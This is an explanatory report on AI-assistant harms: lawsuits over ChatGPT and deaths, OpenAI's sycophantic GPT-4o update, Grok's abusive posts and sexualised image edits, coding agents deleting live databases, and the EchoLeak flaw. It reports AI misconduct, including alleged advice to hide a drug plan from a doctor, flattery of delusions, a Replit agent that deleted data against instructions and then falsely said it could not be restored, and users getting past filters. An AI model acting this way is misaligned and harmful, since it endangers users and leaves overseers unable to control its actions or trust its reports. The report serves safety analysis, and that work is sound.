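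OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

OpenAI also alleges that Adam got around its safeguards, which its terms of use forbid, and points out that its FAQ page warns users to verify ChatGPT's output. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). The suit is now part of a coordinated group in San Francisco, and no court has ruled on what caused the death.

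### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. News reports present the killing as fact, but all claims about ChatGPT's role in it are allegations.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its partner Microsoft in December 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. It also alleges that Altman overrode safety objections to the model's release in 2024 and that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Fortune (2025) calls the suit the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

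About three weeks later, Soelberg's own estate and Emily Lyons sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI argued that this suit was too similar to the bank's, but in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss it. He cited "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter", according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing. Two courts may examine the same conversations and reach different conclusions.

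### Bowen Wan's epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old machine-learning engineer at Amazon in Seattle, took lamotrigine to prevent epileptic seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives their account in most detail. Amazon had told Wan it was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug would make her less fluent in interviews. Her parents allege that on 16 January 2026 GPT-4o gave her a plan to reduce her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero over about 25 days.

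She saw a doctor on 29 January. Her parents allege that ChatGPT had advised her not to mention the plan, and that it praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about 12 February, roughly two days after the plan would have brought her dose to zero. The medical examiner found that the cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a finding also reported in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026). According to the complaint, her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's stated range.

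That low level supports the claim that she had largely stopped taking the drug. It does not prove that stopping killed her, because sudden death also occurs in people who take their epilepsy medicine as prescribed. The plan's speed is also a weak reason to blame it, because the drug's US label calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, and the alleged plan took longer.

The alleged advice to keep the plan secret matters more. In STPA's terms, Wan's doctor was a controller who relied on two sources of feedback, what Wan said and the blood test. If the allegation is true, the assistant helped to remove both, and the doctor lost the chance to object or to try another drug.

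OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after the date her parents give for her death. The parents are seeking damages and changes to ChatGPT's safeguards on medical advice. They also accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has yet tested any of these claims.

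### The wider docket

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 California lawsuits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, but Adam Raine's father and Adams's executor opposed it. Five of the eight cases in the original request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

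Other lawsuits allege psychological injury. According to Good Morning America, one plaintiff, Jacob Irwin, said his conversations with ChatGPT "turned into flattery" and then into grandiose ideas. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the filings and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

Several suits filed in mid-2026 concern medical advice. Sam Nelson's parents allege that he died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 after following ChatGPT's advice, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. A pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

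Suits over suicide and mental illness also continued. In May, Paul Hebert alleged that ChatGPT had harmed him psychologically over several months and that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications, according to Tech Observer. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

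Five more private suits followed on 13 and 14 October, one of them a proposed class action about children's data. In another, a Lebanese father, Charbel Habib, alleges that ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son Mathias into dark philosophical conversations before the boy's suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, also filed suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation left them with psychosis.

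By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No verdict is known in any of them. Some of the suits concern events in 2025, and OpenAI had reported after the February order that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file a number of new cases, so the rise from 12 suits to 33 in ten months does not show that harm nearly tripled.

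Nine states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation, according to Rinkerman (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. Their examples of harm include encouragement of violence, suicide and delusions, and dangerous medical advice.

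A state that sues over misleading claims generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so its case may be easier to win than a family's. The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so together they add little more evidence than one would.

### Failures that recur in the complaints

A safety team can add an alleged failure to its hazard list before a court decides whether it happened. Five kinds appear repeatedly.

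| Alleged failure mode | Example from the suits |
|---|---|
| Offering help, then undercutting it | Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on suicide; OpenAI says it also directed him to help more than 100 times |
| Agreeing with false beliefs | Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him |
| Discouraging contact with others | Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT told her to hide her plan from her doctor |
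| Weakening over a long period of use | Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour over several months |
| Detecting warning signs without acting | Habib alleges that his son asked ChatGPT whether to kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone |

In a statement published in August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that over a long one "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent and correctly receives a hotline number, but many messages later gets an answer that breaks the company's rules. The statement describes the product in general and does not establish what happened in any plaintiff's conversation.

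The example also shows how the fourth failure in the table could lead to the first. A long log might contain many good referrals and still end in a dangerous answer, so the Raines' account and OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals could both be true.

OpenAI later reported that an updated model was more than 95 per cent reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. The risk to a user depends on whether the company scored individual replies or whole conversations. If 95 per cent of replies complied and failures were independent, a user who received 20 replies would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one bad one, compared with 5 per cent if the figure referred to whole conversations.

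The lawyers for the original group attribute several of these failures to deliberate design, citing a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery and round-the-clock availability, which they allege can displace human relationships. The Decoder mentions a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The paper may help to show the company's commercial aims, but it is not evidence that anyone instructed the model to keep users away from their families.

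It is less obvious what an assistant should do once it detects danger. Ending the conversation, as some families argue the assistant should have done, could leave a person alone without a referral. Alerting the emergency services would sometimes save a life, but would also send police to people who were writing fiction or describing an old crisis. Alerting a trained reviewer, who could read the conversation before deciding what to do, would avoid some of these errors but reduce the user's privacy.

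### What the assistant said

To connect a death with an assistant, a family has to show what the assistant said and that its words changed what the person did. The family may also have to show that a safer design was feasible and the outcome foreseeable.

Software keeps a record of the conversations, but a complaint needs to include only enough facts to support a claim, so its writers choose the messages that help them. Quoting everything would also bury the important passages and publish a dead person's private thoughts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the Raines quoted only selected excerpts, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The public therefore cannot check either side's account.

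OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is also selective, because it does not show when ChatGPT gave them or what followed. The same total could come from a log in which ChatGPT gives a referral every time the user mentions suicide and refuses all requests for help with it. It could also come from a log in which ChatGPT gives 90 referrals in the first month and 10 in the last, when the danger is greatest, and answers harmful questions in between.

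The full log would show which of these is closer to the truth. It would also show whether the user found a way past a safeguard on their own or followed the assistant's suggestion, which matters to OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine broke its terms. The court would also need OpenAI's internal records to find out which version of the model replied, what the filters flagged and whether any employee saw the alerts.

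### Whether the words changed what the person did

Even a complete log cannot show what someone would have done without the assistant. People may talk to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, and Sarma raised the same possibility about mania. OpenAI's argument about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is serious because his risk may have been high whatever ChatGPT wrote.

Prior illness does not by itself defeat a claim. California's usual test is whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, and the conduct need not be the only cause. A vulnerable person may also be easier to influence. The man with bipolar disorder whose suit Carroll describes could argue that his illness made flattery more dangerous to him, while OpenAI could argue that the illness explains the attempt.

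The Habib family's lawyers, by contrast, say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This makes prior illness a less likely explanation, but ChatGPT is not the only one left, because teenagers can hide distress from their families.

In a suicide case, the immediate cause of death is usually clear, and the dispute is over what led the person to act. The uncertainty is different in the medical cases. Wan allegedly asked for a schedule and followed it, so the log and the low drug level could together be good evidence that the advice changed her behaviour. It is harder to show that stopping the drug led to her death.

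If Adam Raine ignored 100 referrals to help, OpenAI can argue that he was determined and that a better assistant would have changed nothing. His parents can reply that a referral is less effective when the same assistant also gives him help it should withhold. A log of his responses to the referrals, including any sign that he was close to telling someone, would help decide between these explanations.

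### Whether a safer design was feasible

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, according to The San Francisco Focal. If the court agrees, the families will not be able to rely on *strict product liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They would then have to prove negligence, meaning that OpenAI failed to take such care. The families reply that ChatGPT's defects lie in design choices, as they would in a machine.

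A product can be defective in California if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The Raines make the first argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The second test depends partly on whether a safer alternative was practicable. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) discusses the dispute over whether anyone can show such an alternative for a language model.

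Fairly good evidence indicates that developers can now build safer models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. Peart and colleagues also found wide differences between the current models they tested. But a model built in 2026 does not prove that OpenAI could have built one like it in 2024. To show that, the families would need documents from the time, such as test results that revealed the problem or records of a proposed fix that managers rejected.

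Preventing some of the alleged failures would have required much less than a new model. A rule against telling patients to hide a medication change from their doctor seems to have almost no downside for users. A rule against discussing suicide would be equally simple, but it would fail people who ask for help. Wan's parents therefore have a stronger feasibility argument about the alleged secrecy than a family would have in arguing that ChatGPT should have recognised unspoken despair.

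### Whether the outcome was foreseeable

A developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot predict which of them will come to harm, but the families argue that it could predict the kind of harm. OpenAI's statement of August 2025, which described how its safeguards could fail, helps their argument, particularly for later deaths. Wan died less than six months after the statement. Adam Raine died before it, so the important question in his case is how long OpenAI had known about the weakness. The company wrote only that it had learned of it "over time".

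OpenAI replied that Wan used an older version, but that defense would not apply in every case. Habib alleges that ChatGPT failed his son in March and April 2026, after the company had retired GPT-4o. If he is right, at least some of the problem persisted after that model.

Violence against other people is harder to foresee because the company would have to predict a crime. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is strongest if the messages looked like ordinary questions, and would be weaker if a user had described a delusion about a particular person for months, as Soelberg allegedly did about his mother.

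The same distinction affects the defence that the user was responsible. A court could reasonably reduce a company's share of the blame if an adult made a dangerous choice after fair warning, or if a user made the developer's task harder by deliberately lying to get past a safeguard. But safety engineers plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a distressed teenager trying to get past a refusal is an obvious example. OpenAI's terms of use may shift some legal responsibility to the user, but they would not stop the teenager from trying. Adams's estate does not face this defence in the same form, because she was not the one using ChatGPT.

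## Company accounts of failed releases and damaging actions

Families who sue a developer usually need a court order to see its test results and release decisions. Developers sometimes publish a little of this material themselves, generally after many users have noticed a failure. OpenAI did so twice within a week in spring 2025.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

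The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes replies, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

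An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

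The update went through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Good enough for release | Mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it | People often like flattery |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said it "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave the other results more weight |

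The trial was a particularly poor check on this fault because it shared a common cause of failure with the new reward signal. Both relied on users' approval, so the trial was likely to favor the same flattery.

OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that people who tried the version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. They also report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too inclined to prolong conversations, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's account says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing.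 Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy outside the formal tests, but OpenAI's wording makes the warning sound vaguer than its staff remember it.

Late on Sunday 27 April, after seeing users' reactions, OpenAI changed the system instructions, which it could do quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had therefore been in use for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update harmed. Adam Raine, whose parents' lawsuit also concerns GPT-4o, died on 11 April, so this update cannot have contributed to his death.

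Restoring an earlier version of a model removes a hazard only if that version was safe. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the March update, which Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be used to compare the March and April models because they involve more than one version and the count does not establish what caused the crises.

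The hazard was that a user about to make a decision would believe the assistant had judged it sound, when training had only made the assistant more likely to agree. OpenAI had no sycophancy test whose results could stop a release, which seems a serious omission given that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI also overruled the feedback from its testers. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not yet for signs of distress, so the company had no feedback of that kind.

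OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems, including hallucination, block a launch even when the figures looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. These measures address the failures it described, but they will be hardest to apply when a questionable version makes ChatGPT more popular. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

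### Grok's abusive posts of July 2025

The update to GPT-4o changed the model itself. A company can also change an assistant's behaviour within hours by altering its instructions, as happened with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a public thread, and it answers there.

On 8 July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler", named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with Jewish people, and produced violent rape stories when users asked for them. It also accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating children's deaths in a flood. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok attached the accusation to an account that appears unrelated to her, and that the screenshot seems to come from a video made at least four years before the flood.

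xAI (2025) traced the posts to a change in its code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which attached an old set of instructions to Grok's current ones. Engineers ran experiments, including *ablations*, in which they removed parts of the text to see what changed. They blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hatred, an assistant that follows the second instruction will tend to add to it. A reviewer who read that line on its own might well have approved it.

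xAI tests each new model separately and then again with Grok's instructions and tools attached. This change entered through other code upstream, and the company did not explain how it got past those tests. A useful safeguard would have been to rerun them whenever any part of the text sent to the model changed. A check on replies before they appeared in public might also have helped. The Grok account announced that evening that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that any earlier check of this kind was inadequate.

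Staff noticed the problem in the morning but did not disable Grok on X until 3:13 p.m. The change was active for 16 hours, including at least three after staff noticed the problem.

At the time, NPR pointed instead to an instruction, added the previous weekend, that Grok should "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed this line on 8 July but did not list it among the causes in its later statement. If the abuse began only after the Monday night change, the timing supports xAI's explanation, though the weekend instruction may have made the abuse worse. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) adds that Musk blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts", even though some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Outsiders would need the results of xAI's experiments to decide between these accounts.

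Two months earlier, Grok had repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The later failure had a similar cause, which suggests that xAI still had too little control over the text that reached the model.

### Sexualised images of real people

xAI did not want Grok to write the posts of July 2025. The following winter, users used Grok's photo editing, a function xAI had deliberately provided, against other people. They asked Grok to edit photographs so that real women and children appeared undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok complied.

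The fullest account comes from a regulator, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It shows how several product decisions, each of them easy to defend, built up the danger:

- In about April 2025, users became able to ask the Grok account to edit images in public threads, where the results were public by default.
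- In July 2025, a new model became better at preserving the original person's face.
- On 23 and 24 December 2025, an "Edit Image" button appeared on images across X, including other people's.

A better likeness helps someone editing their own holiday photograph but makes a fake sexual image more harmful to its victim, so higher accuracy would not have solved this problem. The user gives the command and judges the result, while the victim has no part in the exchange and may find out only after strangers have seen the image.

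xAI's policy forbade pornographic depictions of people, and its filters looked for certain words. Users got round the filters. The companies called these users "adversarial", but safety engineers would regard such requests as reasonably foreseeable misuse. xAI had in fact foreseen them. Its privacy assessment mentioned that somebody might use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation, and it treated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk. The commissioner found that it had not considered the possibility that a large number of users would do this. Nor had xAI assessed the Grok account on X separately, because it saw the account as merely another way to reach existing services. But the account published its images to everyone in the thread, which greatly increased the exposure.

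The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41 per cent of its image posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, put the total for women, men and children at about 3 million, or 65 per cent. The centre examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children must therefore rest on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" is a larger source of uncertainty, and an image alone can't show whether the person agreed to it.

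X's own figures are much smaller and less informative. By March 2026 it had removed 126 posts in Canada after users reported them. xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images in its separate Grok app.

X and xAI learned of the problem on 28 December. On 3 January, X publicly blamed the users who wrote the requests, and Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that it did not apologize for how Grok worked. The companies placed technical restrictions on the Grok account on 8 January, 11 days after learning of the problem, and say they extended these restrictions to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. According to DW, X announced that same day that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Engadget later wrote that the separate app reportedly still made such edits.

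X told the commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but did not give the original total. AI Forensics, an independent group, found a larger improvement using a slightly different measure. Among the Grok images it examined, the share showing people in minimal clothing fell from more than half in the last week of December to close to 10 per cent in mid-January. This measure would count a picture of a swimmer, but it does not depend on X's definition of a violation.

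X and xAI said that users bear primary responsibility. The commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially, so they had to make sure that the people shown had consented. In June 2026 the commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could prove that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies declined, saying that new safeguards made suspension unnecessary, but accepted the other recommendations, which included annual outside audits. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cited the case when it called for powers to fine companies and order them to comply.

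Other regulators have yet to reach a decision. The European Commission opened its case in January 2026 to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The British inquiry was still open in October but was by then limited to X's duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

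### Agents that delete data

An assistant that can operate other software may do damage directly, without persuading anyone. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when Lemkin tried it.

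In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, lost a live database while using Anthropic's Claude Code to manage his cloud services through Terraform, a program that creates and removes them according to a written plan. The file recording which services already existed was on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. After he supplied the old file, the agent ran a command that removed everything listed in it, including the database behind his courses. In a detailed public account, Grigorev accepted much of the blame for letting the agent run such commands.

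| | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent could write to the live database; the ban on changes was only an instruction | The agent could run commands that destroyed live services |
| Backups | An earlier state of the database remained available | Automatic backups disappeared with the database |
| Recovery | Lemkin restored the data himself | Amazon's support staff found a copy and restored it after about a day |
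| Known loss | Time and confidence in the product | About a day's interruption and higher hosting costs |
| Later safeguards | Replit separated development databases from live ones | Grigorev added separate backups and protection against deletion, and took over the destructive commands himself |

In both cases the users got their data back, so "deleted" in a headline exaggerates the final loss. The recovery at DataTalks.Club was partly luck, because Grigorev did not know that Amazon held another copy.

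Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it failed because nothing outside the model enforced it. The STPA-based rules for tools are meant to close this gap. A careless employee with the same access could also have deleted the database, so engineers can use ordinary safeguards, such as withholding permission to delete and keeping a backup the agent can't reach. The agent's false statement about recovery was a separate failure, and a less persistent user might have believed it and given up on data that was still there.

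### Hazards with no known victim

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could have used it to obtain confidential information without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said, when the details became public in June 2025, that no customers had been affected. Outsiders cannot check this because they don't have access to the necessary records. Even if no customers were affected, the flaw was a hazard because an attacker could have found it before the researchers did.

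The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a near miss during a test that July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted.

### Company accounts and accident reports

Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered that a new reward signal had weakened an old one. Company accounts are the best available evidence on such causes, and they are most believable where they embarrass the company, as when OpenAI admitted overruling its testers. They are weaker evidence of how much harm followed, which a company may not know and has little reason to publish. How much they disclose can also change within days. OpenAI mentioned the testers' doubts only in its second account, published three days after the first. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the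 first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a technical outage.

Companies have less choice over how accidents are reported in aviation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, a state authority investigates an accident independently to prevent another, without assigning blame. The annex also sets out what the final report must contain. The table compares some of these requirements with OpenAI's second account and xAI's statement of July 2025.

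| Aviation heading | OpenAI on GPT-4o | xAI on Grok's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | Dates of release, detection and withdrawal | Times of the change and the shutdown |
| Injuries and damage | Kinds of possible harm, with no count | Kinds of bad reply, with no count |
| Condition of the equipment | Describes the new reward signal but not its weight | Lists the added instructions but does not show the faulty code |
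| Tests | General results, with no scores | Lines blamed by the experiments, with no figures |
| Organisation and management | Explains why the company released the update | Does not explain who approved the change |
| Safety recommendations | Six improvements that OpenAI chose itself | Three fixes that xAI chose itself |

Both companies published their accounts within about a week, while an aviation authority aims to finish its final report within a year. That speed is valuable for a product that may change again next month. Aviation investigators can provide both speed and thoroughness because they normally send a short preliminary report within 30 days and then continue their work.

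The Canadian report on Grok is closer to the aviation model. The commissioner quoted the companies' own risk assessments, compared them with what happened, and published the companies' objections alongside the findings. Without that investigation, the public would probably not know that xAI had considered the risk of sexualised deepfakes and rated it low.

Companies could reasonably object that a full report would expose users' private conversations. Air accident investigators face a similar problem with cockpit recordings, which capture people's last words. Annex 13 restricts the release of these recordings, and the final report includes only the parts relevant to understanding the accident.

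## Conversation logs, usage statistics and surveys

A developer has to search an enormous number of private conversations to find out how many of its users are in crisis. It therefore uses software for most of the reading and publishes the results as percentages.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave three such percentages. The company wrote guides to the signs of each kind of distress, asked outside clinicians to review them, and estimated how many users showed those signs in a given week. The last column below multiplies each percentage by the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman had claimed earlier that month.

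| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

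Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* described the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but OpenAI had counted people whose messages showed possible signs of illness, whatever they had come for. OpenAI also did not count how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Someone who mentions a suicide plan, receives a crisis number and calls it is included in the 1.2 million. The figures would also leave out the pharmacy's customer with the bleeding ulcer.

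To estimate harm, OpenAI would also need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly to these people and how often a bad reply changed what they did. It said that recent changes had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide by an estimated 65 per cent, but did not give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. OpenAI published a 9 per cent failure rate for GPT-5 on a test about suicide and self-harm, but it had chosen unusually difficult conversations, so multiplying 1.2 million by 9 per cent would not show how many people received a bad reply.

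OpenAI called the percentages initial estimates that might change materially. It does not appear to have updated them, although *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) mentions that the company has released its first report on teenagers' use.

### Comparing a week with a year

In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5 per cent of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and about 1.4 per cent had made a plan. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent is lower, but it covers only a week.

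If everyone in the survey who made a plan had it for just one week of the year, about 0.03 per cent of adults would have a plan in an average week. If they all had it throughout the year, the weekly figure would be 1.4 per cent. OpenAI's estimate lies between the two, so the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT's users are at higher or lower risk than other people. The survey also used direct questions, while OpenAI could count only people who wrote something revealing to ChatGPT.

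The weekly figure is equally hard to turn into a yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same users are counted every week, to about 62 million, if they are different each week.

### When detection errors outnumber real cases

OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a rare disease, where false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they did in the clinical-dialogue calculation. Readers therefore have to infer the true rate from a published percentage.

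If a detection system flags 0.07 per cent of 800 million users, estimating how many users really show signs of psychosis or mania requires the system's error rates. OpenAI's announcement does not give those rates, so the ones used here are invented.

| Users without signs whom it wrongly flags | Real cases it detects | True share of users | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.07% | 560,000 |
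| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.12% | 960,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 7 in 10,000 | No real cases to detect | 0% | 0 |

The system in the last row would classify 99.93 per cent of healthy users correctly, but all 560,000 of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors before publishing, but it does not say so. Its estimate is good evidence that these conversations make up a small share of use, but much weaker evidence that the true number is close to 560,000.

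### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

An assistant can also harm users by gradually taking over their judgement, which is harder to define than a crisis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

They define a person as *disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Because someone's real values are rarely clear from a conversation, they mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the possibility that a conversation could have one of these effects. A visit to a doctor also has some disempowerment potential by their definition, because the doctor controls the treatment and shapes the patient's understanding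 of the illness, but whether the visit disempowers the patient depends on what the doctor does.

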